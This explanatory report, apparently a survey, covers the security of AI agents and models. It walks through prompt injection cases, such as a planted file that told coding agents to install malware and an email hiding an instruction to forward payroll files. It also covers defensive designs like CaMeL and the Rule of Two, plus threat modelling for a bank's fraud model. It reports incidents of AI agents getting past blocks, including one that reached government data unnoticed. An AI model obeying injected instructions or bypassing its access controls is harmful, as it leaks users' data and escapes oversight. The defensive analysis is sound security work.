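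According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the security firm Forever Security found a file of malicious instructions for coding agents on a customer's computer and stopped the attack before it did any meaningful damage. The instructions told the agent to install malware and hand over access tokens. The firm reproduced the attack with two leading coding agents but could not establish how the file had arrived. This is a single firm's account of its own success, so it needs some caution. The case also shows how attackers can combine manipulating a model with conventional malware. The malware was about two years old and came from an earlier campaign, and the attackers' only change was to ask a coding agent to install it.

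Researchers' demonstrations are far more numerous and should be counted separately, because they show what criminals could do and normally have no victims. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July.

As of October 2026, there were still few confirmed cases of criminals fooling AI agents. The best-documented abuse of AI services involves stolen keys and false accounts, as in the Storm-2139 case. OWASP's ranking is consistent with that, because it put prompt injection first based on practitioners' votes rather than recorded incidents. However, some victims may record an injection as an ordinary data leak.

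### When AI looks for the software bugs

The comparison also depends on how secure ordinary software is, and AI is changing that quickly. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a preview version of Claude Mythos helped identify 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Earlier tests with a Claude Opus model had found 22, of which 14 were highly severe. Nobody had disclosed how severe the 271 were, so many of them may be minor.

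Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out whole attacks on simulated company networks, from getting in to reaching the final target. AISI found that Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at these multi-step attacks. But AISI says that its simulated networks have no active defenders, lack many normal security tools and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms. Models may therefore do worse against better-defended networks. Kobie, in *AI is getting better at security*, reports that AISI considered it unclear how these abilities would work against real systems.

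The National's *AI 'less safe' for keeping secrets than most people assume* (2026) reports that AI companies have admitted that their own models broke into other organisations' computers. Meta said in August that one of its models had hacked three companies, and Google made a similar admission about Gemini in the autumn. In Australia, an OpenAI agent doing research bypassed the blocks meant to stop it and reached government data, and nobody noticed for months. These incidents show AI agents getting past conventional protections outside a laboratory, although they don't show how good those protections were. They were not criminal attacks and should not be counted as attacks on models.

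Early in 2026 the expert view was more reassuring. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* covered a finding from that year's International AI Safety Report that later events have made at least partly out of date. Another of the report's findings has held up better. According to Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world's biggest AI risk review*, there was strong evidence that criminals and states were using AI in their attacks, but it was uncertain whether this had made attacks more numerous or more severe.

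Defenders can use the same tools, and for conventional software they get more from each flaw they find. Once a flaw is patched, criminals can no longer exploit it against users who install the patch. NCC Group, which sells security services, lists this among the defenders' advantages in its comments, *International AI Safety Report*, along with easier access to the most capable models. The advantage in access may be short-lived. In AISI's 2025 tests, models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones on cyber tasks, and the gap has since narrowed.

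Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers. ComplexDiscovery's *2026 AI Safety Report Flags Escalating Threats* mentions that defenders lack standard ways to check the quality of AI security tools. A criminal can try an unreliable tool on a hundred hospitals and keep whatever works, but a hospital that lets such a tool rewrite its patient records system could damage the system itself. Many organisations are also slow to install existing patches, as they were with Heartbleed, and finding flaws faster gives them more patches to install.

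In the short term, AI may make neglected conventional software an even more attractive target. Well-maintained software could become safer, because its flaws are numerous but finite, and their number will fall if developers fix them faster than they write new ones. Models have no comparable process, since developers can train a model on every attack that an AI system finds and still not know how many remain. If conventional software does become safer, attackers will have more reason to target models and people. RUSI, a British defence research institute, expects that if both sides have similar tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where humans still add something, including the use of insiders willing to betray their employer.

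## Which designs limit the damage when the model is fooled?

If attackers do turn to models, their gain depends on what a fooled model can do. An assistant might read a manager's email, search her private files and send messages for her. A stranger could then send her an email containing a hidden instruction to find the payroll file and forward it. Training cannot guarantee that the assistant will ignore the instruction, so something other than the model has to stop the file from leaving the company.

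Security engineers therefore rely on *deterministic safeguards*, which are ordinary code outside the model that applies the same rules every time. They design these safeguards as if the attacker had written the model's output. David C advises designers to focus more on safeguards that constrain a system's actions than on keeping malicious text away from the model. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set a stricter requirement in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Once an agent has read untrusted text, they want that text to be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

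One simple way to limit the damage is to use a mail program that blocks payroll files from leaving the company. The model is as easy to fool as before, but no wording in an email can change what the mail program does, so the safety of the payroll files depends on conventional software.

### Taking rights away from the assistant

David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection". Under this rule, when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. For example, a stranger can't open a manager's files or send mail in her name, so once her AI assistant has opened a stranger's email, it can't either, though it can still summarise the email for her.

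Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves that withdrawing an assistant's tools works as a safeguard if the system removes every tool a hidden instruction could use, does so no later than the first untrusted text, and never gives the tools back. If the assistant reads an untrusted email, opens a private file, and only then loses the ability to send messages, an instruction hidden in the email can act before the tool is withdrawn. Withdrawing the tool after the assistant reads the email but before it opens the file can also be too late, because the assistant may still hold private data from an earlier session. The proof covers assistants that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted, and hidden instructions that each trigger a single action.

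Dongol also defines what should count as a leak. He compares the assistant with an imaginary one that has the same plan and safeguards but never obeys untrusted text. Let $V(s, m)$ be what the attacker sees when the private data is $s$ and the attacker sends email $m$, and let $V_0$ be the same for the imaginary assistant. Roughly, the assistant is secure if, for any two possible values $s$ and $s'$ of the private data,

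$$V(s,m) \ne V(s',m) \text{ for some } m \;\Rightarrow\; V_0(s,m') \ne V_0(s',m') \text{ for some } m'$$

A hidden instruction must not make the assistant reveal anything that an ordinary email could not have made it reveal. If the manager wants the assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker gains nothing by planting an instruction to send the calendar. Obeying an instruction to send her password-reset code, however, would be a leak. As Dongol points out, an assistant that refuses every action also meets this requirement, so developers have to test its usefulness separately.

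### Which abilities should not go together?

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three, as the email assistant does, into handing over the data.

Removing any one of them prevents the theft, but external communication is hard to remove completely. An assistant that cannot send mail may still load an image or show the manager a link, and either web address can contain stolen data. Willison lists more than a dozen products where people found this kind of weakness, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of these weaknesses, usually by blocking the route the data took out.

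Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from theft to other damage. It names three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants agents to follow what it calls the "Agents Rule of Two". An agent should have at most two of these three properties in a session: it can process untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can communicate externally or change state, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or some other reliable check must validate them.

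The assistant could give up A by reading mail only from people the manager trusts, or B by working without access to her files and inbox. It could give up C by sending messages only to trusted recipients, or only after she has checked the draft. Meta allows an agent to switch from one pair to another during a session. For example, it can browse the web first and open internal systems later, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate before opening them.

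An attacker can still do harm through an agent that has only two of the three properties. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe. A fooled assistant with no access to private data could still send abusive messages in the manager's name. An assistant with A and B could give her a false summary. Meta counts this among the less serious consequences that its rule does not cover. An assistant with B and C relies on trusted senders being who they appear to be, and an attacker with a colleague's stolen password can pose as that colleague.

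### How CaMeL works

These rules take away abilities the manager may want. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, describes CaMeL, a design that lets an agent keep those abilities but controls how it uses data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains CaMeL's main parts and proposes an extension. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to send the June report to the address in her accountant's latest email.

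1. A language model called the planner sees her request but none of her email. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python, roughly like this:

```
email   = latest_email(sender="accountant")
address = quarantined_model("find the address", email)
report  = find_file("June report")
send(report, to=address)
```

2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan. The email cannot add a line, because the planner has finished before the interpreter opens it.
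3. The interpreter gives the email to a separate *quarantined* model, which has no tools. It stores that model's answer as `address`, and the planner never reads it.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. The address gets a label showing that it came from an email. The report's label might allow only the manager, her accountant and the finance team to read it.
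5. Before each tool call, a rule written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or refuses the call. One such rule might be that a file can go only to people who are allowed to read it.

The labels are needed because an attacker can corrupt the data that a correct plan uses. If someone breaks into the accountant's account and sends a false address, the plan stays the same but would deliver the report to the attacker. The rule in the last step blocks this because the attacker is not a permitted reader. It would also block the report if the accountant had started using a new address that nobody had added to the list.

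### What the benchmarks show

On AgentDojo, the test with office tasks and planted instructions, an agent using OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, according to results cited in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). No attack covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which makes it more expensive to run. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) says the loss of function is comparatively modest and should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

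A later test is less encouraging. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 tasks in the workplace messaging app Slack. They compared it with their own system, Elba, in which the agent writes programs and an automatic checker rejects any that violate the developer's restrictions. Unlike CaMeL's planner, an Elba agent can read some data before deciding what to do next. The table shows how many tasks each system completed when nobody was attacking.

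| Model | CaMeL, data rules off | CaMeL, data rules on | Elba, data rules off | Elba, data rules on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

CaMeL still separates the planner from the quarantined model when its data rules are off, so that column doesn't represent an undefended agent. The rules alone reduced the number of completed tasks from between 13 and 17 to between 4 and 6. The same models completed most of the tasks with the rules off, so better models may recover less of the lost function than *Can CaMeLs Talk?* expects. The test covered only 21 tasks in one setting, and Zhou and colleagues were promoting a competing system.

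Both systems resisted all of AgentDojo's planted attacks, even with the rules off, so those attacks could not measure what the rules added. Zhou and colleagues then changed Elba so that any model reading a planted instruction was given it as its task. With the rules off, between 16% and 42% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With the rules on, none succeeded in 735 runs per model, although the team overruled the benchmark's scoring in 29 runs where they found no actual violation. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 67–76% to 40–48%. This is a better test of a safeguard than most, because its result does not depend on how hard the model is to fool.

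Narisetty and colleagues, of the security firm LaunchSafe, warn that developers have tested systems of this kind mostly on attacks chosen before the defence existed. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues later attacked had also looked strong in such tests. The LaunchSafe team tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. Progent cut the success rate of ordinary attacks on a small model from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded no more often, at 2.6%. The team calls this a single small data point because it used one handwritten attack on a weak model.

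### Simpler patterns and what they give up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that limit how much untrusted text can influence an agent. CaMeL is an example of one of them, code-then-execute.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Any request the developers did not foresee |
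| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading untrusted text | The freedom to change course after reading something |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns only a yes, a number or a category | Tasks that do not divide into small questions |
| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools | Decisions that depend on the content of the text |
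| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before anything runs it on untrusted data | Tasks too unpredictable to program in advance |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's words before the model writes its answer | Answers that respond to details of what the user said |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a fixed plan to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because a stranger's message should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. But the plan fixes only the actions, so if the manager asks the assistant to reply to the stranger, a hidden instruction could still make it put private information in the reply. Rules about data give more protection against this, but in Zhou and colleagues' test they accounted for most of CaMeL's lost function.

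Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining design patterns and building agents for particular applications. They think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

### Approvals and faulty rules

Human approval can restore some of the lost function, but its safety depends on what the person approves. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves a reply, and the safeguard then lets the model send any one message. A hidden instruction causes the model to send private data instead of the reply. If the user approves the exact message, the safeguard lets the model send only that message.

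People also stop reading approval requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions, and Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning. Even a careful manager could miss data that an attacker has hidden in invisible characters. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that approving each message does not stop the assistant from reading sensitive files or leaking them by another permitted route.

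The rules can contain mistakes. According to Zhou and colleagues, a fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let some forbidden commands through in March 2026. When the agent joined several commands together, the software checked only the first against the list of forbidden ones. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some features of Python make CaMeL's plans hard to analyse, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

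Labels can be wrong from the start. If someone tricks the manager into pasting a stranger's text into her request, CaMeL treats the text as hers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for agents, notes that CaMeL assumes the request is trustworthy and the rules are correct. It also notes that several transfers can together leak data even when the rules permit each one.

The steps a plan takes can also reveal private data. Suppose the plan opens a certain web page only if a private file mentions a merger. The page's owner can learn about the merger from the visit, without receiving any of the file. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated leaks of this general kind in their own system.

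Some of these faults are ordinary bugs that engineers can patch, but someone still has to write rules that match what the organisation wants. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices finds that a software subscription is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing the subscription means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do.

### Are companies using these designs?

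As of October 2026, coarse controls are common. Zhou and colleagues write that production systems commonly run agents in *sandboxes*, which restrict the files and network connections a program can reach. Google's Chrome browser limits which websites its agent may read or change. OpenAI's August 2026 guide advises companies not to let untrusted text alone authorise important actions, but the guide is not evidence of how many companies follow this advice.

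Finer controls are harder to adopt. According to Narisetty and colleagues, a company has to rewrite its agent to use CaMeL but can add Progent to an existing agent. They mention a deployed version of FIDES, another system that labels data, but do not say how many people use it. The results for CaMeL, Elba and Progent come from benchmarks, which do not measure how much loss of function paying customers would accept.

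Convenience often works against designs that limit damage. Willison reported in 2026 that Anthropic had made auto mode, which reduces approval requests, the default in Claude Code for several subscription plans. Users can also undo a vendor's safeguards by connecting tools from different suppliers. One tool may read private files, another fetch web pages and a third send messages, a combination that no single vendor chose.

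### When the model's judgement is the product

These designs protect the actions around a model, so they help less when the model is used for its judgement. Suppose a bank uses a model to score payments for fraud, and a thief designs a payment that gets a low score. The attack doesn't depend on the model having tools or leaking private data, so restricting either would not stop it. A system like CaMeL would correctly record where the score came from and pass it to the program that releases the money. The bank can limit the size of payments or delay those to new recipients, but these rules also affect the honest customers the model was meant to tell apart from thieves.

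Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find the same limit in recruitment. If a separate model scores each CV, a line hidden in one CV cannot lower another candidate's score, but it can still raise the score of the candidate who hid it.

One proposed medical chatbot answers questions only by showing passages from a drug's information leaflet, so it cannot invent text. An attacker may still be able to make it leave out a warning, even though every passage it shows is genuine. A model that reads scans may output only "tumour" or "no tumour". A deterministic safeguard can check that the output is one of those two answers, but checking whether it is the right one takes a doctor or another model that can read the scan.

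## How should an organisation plan for attackers who keep no rules?

Suppose a bank's fraud model scores every outgoing payment from 0 to 100. The bank sends most payments immediately but holds any that score above 80 until an employee has reviewed them. The bank's security planner would follow the usual steps.

The planner starts by listing what the bank could lose, including money, customers' data, the model file, the records of past fraud that the model learns from, and the ability to make payments. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires an inventory that also shows how such assets depend on each other. At this bank, reviewers' decisions on held payments become training examples, so anyone who can alter those decisions can also alter next month's model.

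Next, the planner ranks possible attackers by their money, skill and access, and considers which are most likely to attack. In 2024 the security firm Mandiant responded to almost four times as many intrusions by people seeking money as by state-backed groups, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Cybercrime* (2025). This is a reason to prepare for attackers seeking money first, although the count leaves out intrusions that nobody noticed.

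The planner then lists each attacker's routes to each asset, including routes that avoid the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's parameters. Only five are in its AI-specific category, and the others include bribery, stolen passwords, wiretaps and armed break-ins.

After choosing controls to block or limit these routes, the bank must decide how much residual risk to accept. The number of attacks per year is hard to predict, partly because attackers repeat whatever works. The largest possible loss is easier to estimate. If a control limits the loss to $c$ per day and the bank takes $t$ days to notice and stop an attack, it loses at most

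$$L = c\,t$$

If the limit is $50,000 per day and the bank takes three days to react, it could lose $150,000. Reacting within one day would cut the possible loss to $50,000 without delaying any honest customer's payment.

Faster detection requires good records. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, because attackers will probably have to refine an attack and their failed attempts can reveal them. At the bank, a burst of held payments might mean that someone is testing an attack. To recover, the bank needs an earlier version of the model and simple written rules to use while the model is switched off. It should also record who made each review decision, so that it can remove a dishonest employee's decisions from the training data.

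### Who enforces each limit?

Every threat model assumes that attackers cannot do certain things. The planner can test each assumption by asking what would stop an attacker who tried. If one of the organisation's own controls would stop the attacker, the assumption is reasonable while that control works. If only the law or the organisation's terms of use forbid the action, the planner should assume that somebody will take it.

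The assumption that a customer can send at most $2,000 per day to new recipients does not depend on the customer's honesty, because the payment software refuses to send more. The assumption that each person has only one account is weaker. The bank's checks of identity documents stop people from opening a second account in their own name, but may not stop someone with stolen documents. The assumption that reviewers decide honestly may depend only on an employment contract and the criminal law.

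The planner has to repeat the test for each attacker. Customers can't exceed the $2,000 limit, but an intruder who can change the payment software can remove it.

The plan should still account for legal limits, because deterrence can affect which attacks the planner prepares for first. But the law should never be the only protection against a loss the organisation could not survive.

### One bank, four attackers

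| Attacker | Controls that fail | What replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| A customer using their own name | Secrecy about which payments the model holds | An account lock after three held payments, and a limit on each account |
| A ring with stolen identities | Limits and locks on single accounts | Limits across all new accounts, and checks on shared recipients and devices |
| A bribed employee | Review by one person, and trust in the training examples | Two reviewers chosen at random, and independent checks on the examples |
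| A state service | Controls on any computer it has entered | Limits and records on separate systems, offline copies and government help |

The customer wants to send money to a friend, claim that a thief took it, and collect a refund. He can learn a little about the model by watching which payments go through, but the account locks after three held payments. He can send at most $2,000 per day. The bank knows who he is, so the threat of prosecution is fairly credible.

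The ring has 200 accounts under stolen names. Under the same limit, it can now send $400,000 per day, and it can have 600 payments held before the last account locks, which may give it enough observations to build a rough copy of the model. The bank could limit immediate payments from all recently opened accounts to a total of $50,000 per day and delay the rest. Having 2,000 identities instead of 200 would then not let the ring steal more through new accounts, but honest new customers would sometimes have to wait.

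The ring might respond by taking over older accounts. However many accounts it uses, the money has to end up somewhere the ring can collect it. The bank should therefore also look for many senders paying the same recipient, and count payments from the same device together.

The bribed employee reviews payments that the model has held. She can release the ring's payments, reveal what the bank is looking for, and label frauds as honest so that the next model learns to let them through. A more robust model would not prevent this, because she acts after the model has correctly held the payment.

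Suppose the ring has bribed two of the bank's 20 reviewers. If software assigns each held payment to one reviewer at random, a bribed one gets it a tenth of the time. If two different reviewers must agree to release it, the chance that both have taken bribes is

$$\frac{2}{20}\times\frac{1}{19}=\frac{1}{190}$$

This works only if the second reviewer examines the payment instead of trusting the first. The bank also needs to protect its training data, for example by comparing reviewers' labels with customers' later complaints and having someone else recheck a random sample.

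A state service could recruit an employee, get its own candidate hired, or break in through a software supplier. If it controls the computer that counts approvals, it can record two approvals without involving either reviewer. The bank then needs controls on systems the attacker has not entered. Different staff can keep a second set of records on a separate network and compare the totals, and another institution can limit how much the bank transfers in a day. The bank should also keep offline copies of its data and model. An ordinary bank cannot expect to keep out a determined state service alone, so its plan for this attacker should focus on limiting the damage, recovering, and getting government help.

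RAND warns against predicting what such an attacker will do from the price of a single attack. Finding a new flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000, but a state that already knows of one can use it again at little extra cost. A bank may therefore be wrong to assume it is too small to justify the expense.

The ranking also needs regular review because weaker attackers can gain new abilities. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that AI available by April 2026 had made hacking much more accessible to people without expertise. In RAND's earlier study, participants had generally struggled even with AI assistance. A planner who assumed in 2025 that an unskilled customer could not break into a server should recheck that assumption.

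### RAND's attacker tiers and security levels

RAND interviewed experts from government, security companies and leading AI companies to define five tiers of attacker and five matching security levels. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some added requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone | Multifactor login, software updates, basic staff training |
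| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Guarded data centres, central records of model copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

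RAND leaves insiders out of SL2's threat model, even though it considers them one of the biggest remaining risks, so meeting SL2 does not show that a company is safe from a bribed employee.

The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed deeply on the highest two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND therefore offers the levels as a rough guide, not as a standard for companies to meet.

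The levels also cover only the theft or copying of a model's weights. RAND leaves out data poisoning, and an attacker can fool a fraud model with a well-designed payment even when the weights are perfectly guarded. The bank can use RAND's ranking of attackers, but it needs its own controls for payments and training data.

Later documents have turned the levels into detailed requirements. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls, which RAND expects organisations can introduce within 6 to 12 months. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with leading AI companies and government partners, describes what the highest level adds to NIST's catalogue of security controls. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to research secrets, which are harder to protect because an employee can pass one on in a short conversation.

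In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that specially designed SL5 facilities for running trained models could be built with proven technology. These facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so they would not suit an ordinary chatbot. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

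There is less evidence that companies meet these levels. According to the forum post *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), Anthropic's policy at the time required strong protection against non-state attackers stealing some models' weights, which is roughly the aim of SL3. Blockchain News reports that the rewritten policy quotes RAND's 2024 judgement on SL5 and separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that AI companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

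### What current standards and laws require

The ETSI standard applies to any organisation that develops or deploys an AI system, including the bank. It requires systems designed to withstand adversarial attacks, a security assessment that includes testing, and a tested recovery plan. If developers cannot resolve a threat, they must tell the organisations using their systems, and those organisations must tell the systems' users.

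ETSI only recommends some useful measures, such as using independent testers and being able to restore a system to a known good state. It does not say which attackers a system must withstand or how often an attack may succeed. Organisations choose controls partly by cost and by their own "corporate risk tolerance", so two banks could follow the standard and accept very different losses. ETSI also acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after organisations apply controls.

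NIST's attack catalogue, written by Vassilev and colleagues, helps a planner list attack routes and possible defences. It does not cover which attackers the bank should expect or how much residual risk the bank should accept.

NIST is also preparing *control overlays*, which adapt controls from its general security catalogue to particular uses of AI. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline for predictive models in January 2026. The outline (NIST, 2026) uses forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants as examples. It assumes that the organisation already has NIST's ordinary controls for systems of moderate importance. Its sample table covers 11 controls and does not reword any of their requirements. The proposed changes mostly explain how to apply the existing requirements to AI, for example by giving models as well as people only the access they need.

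NIST planned to publish the first drafts for public comment by June 2026. On 20 October, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed only the concept paper and the outline, so the planned overlays for language models and agents are still missing. NIST had just renamed the project to comply with an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage. Organisations will be able to adopt NIST's suggestions selectively.

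Article 15 of the EU AI Act is legally binding only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or specify which tier of attacker a system must withstand. Talluri (2026) notes in *AUTO-ART* that legal researchers have found problems in turning the article's terms into technical standards.

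According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The list's entry on credit scoring expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The bank's loan model may therefore fall under Article 15 while its fraud model does not, although criminals have good reason to attack both.

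RAND concludes from studies of industries such as nuclear power and health care that effective security rules need capable institutions, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. Neither ETSI's general principles nor NIST's optional overlays provide all of these.

### How to read a red-team report

Suppose the bank hires four testers for ten days, a total of 40 working days, and they fail to get a fraudulent payment through. A ring of ten people working full-time for six months would put in about 1,250 working days, roughly thirty times as many. The ring can also bribe reviewers and use stolen identities, while the testers had to stay within their contract.

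A failed attack on any defence means little unless the reader knows how hard the testers tried. The test report should therefore state the time, access and methods they had, and any part of the system that was off limits.

The bank can make up for some forbidden methods by giving testers what a criminal would have obtained illegally. It can lend them a reviewer's account so that they don't need to bribe a reviewer, and give them test accounts under 200 invented names and a copy of the model. RAND's SL3 requirements follow the same approach, calling for an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the design and code, and permission to test insider threats.

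Such a test may exaggerate the danger from ordinary customers, because few of them have a copy of the model. The report should therefore give separate results for each kind of access. If testers succeed in three days with the model but fail in ten days without it, the bank learns how much protection it gets from keeping the model secret.

For conventional software, two teams working separately can help estimate how many flaws remain. If one team finds $n_1$ flaws, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, a rough estimate of the total is

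$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If two teams find 10 and 8 flaws in the same software, with 4 in common, the estimated total is 20. They have found 14 different flaws, so about 6 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. For a machine-learning model, the calculation hardly makes sense, because nobody can say whether two similar fraudulent payments exploit one flaw or two.

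Averages can also hide a serious weakness. When Talluri tested leading image classifiers against several kinds of change, their average robustness was 23.5 percentage points higher than their robustness against the worst kind. This finding comes from a single researcher's preprint and needs confirmation. But criminals can choose whichever attack works best, so the bank should ask for the worst result as well as the average.

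A bank that uses AI agents as testers should be especially careful about reassuring results. Talluri cites an experiment in which the best agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of real ones. The agent also had to cope with more complicated code in the real ones, so those defences may not have been stronger. Test results also become outdated, and ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new model and testing it again.

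### Spending on the wrong attack

A bank can spend $2 million on a more robust model while its reviewers still share a password. A thief who learns that password can release any payment the model holds for review. Other gaps are also cheap to exploit. According to RAND, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker complete remote control of a computer.

RAND generally advises organisations to get one level's controls working well before they invest in the next. The bank should therefore give each reviewer a separate login, install software updates and protect its logs before it pays for tests that use advanced attacks on the model. The exception is work with a long lead time. If the bank will need a separate network in three years, it may have to start building it while it is still fixing basic problems such as passwords.

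### Deciding not to deploy

The risk may still be too high after the bank adds its controls. David C advises that a system may not be a good use for a language model if the system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk from prompt injection. The same reasoning applies to other models when an error could cause a loss that the organisation can neither limit nor reverse.

The decision can differ for each action. The bank might release a payment of $2,000 on the basis of a low score but not one of $1 million, because a single successful attack on the larger payment could cost more than years of faster service are worth. The bank also has to consider that without the model it would rely on written rules and tired reviewers, which thieves can fool too.

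Developers can also restrict who may use a model. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that since April 2026 AI companies have offered some of their most powerful models only to approved users. Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Restricting access reduces the number of people who can misuse a model, but an attacker may still steal an approved user's credentials.

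The bank could also run its model for three months without letting the scores affect any payments. This would reveal ordinary mistakes and show how many honest customers the model would delay. But it would be a poor test of security, because thieves have no reason to adapt to a model that never stops them. So when the bank begins using the scores, it should start with low payment limits and raise them only after seeing how thieves respond.
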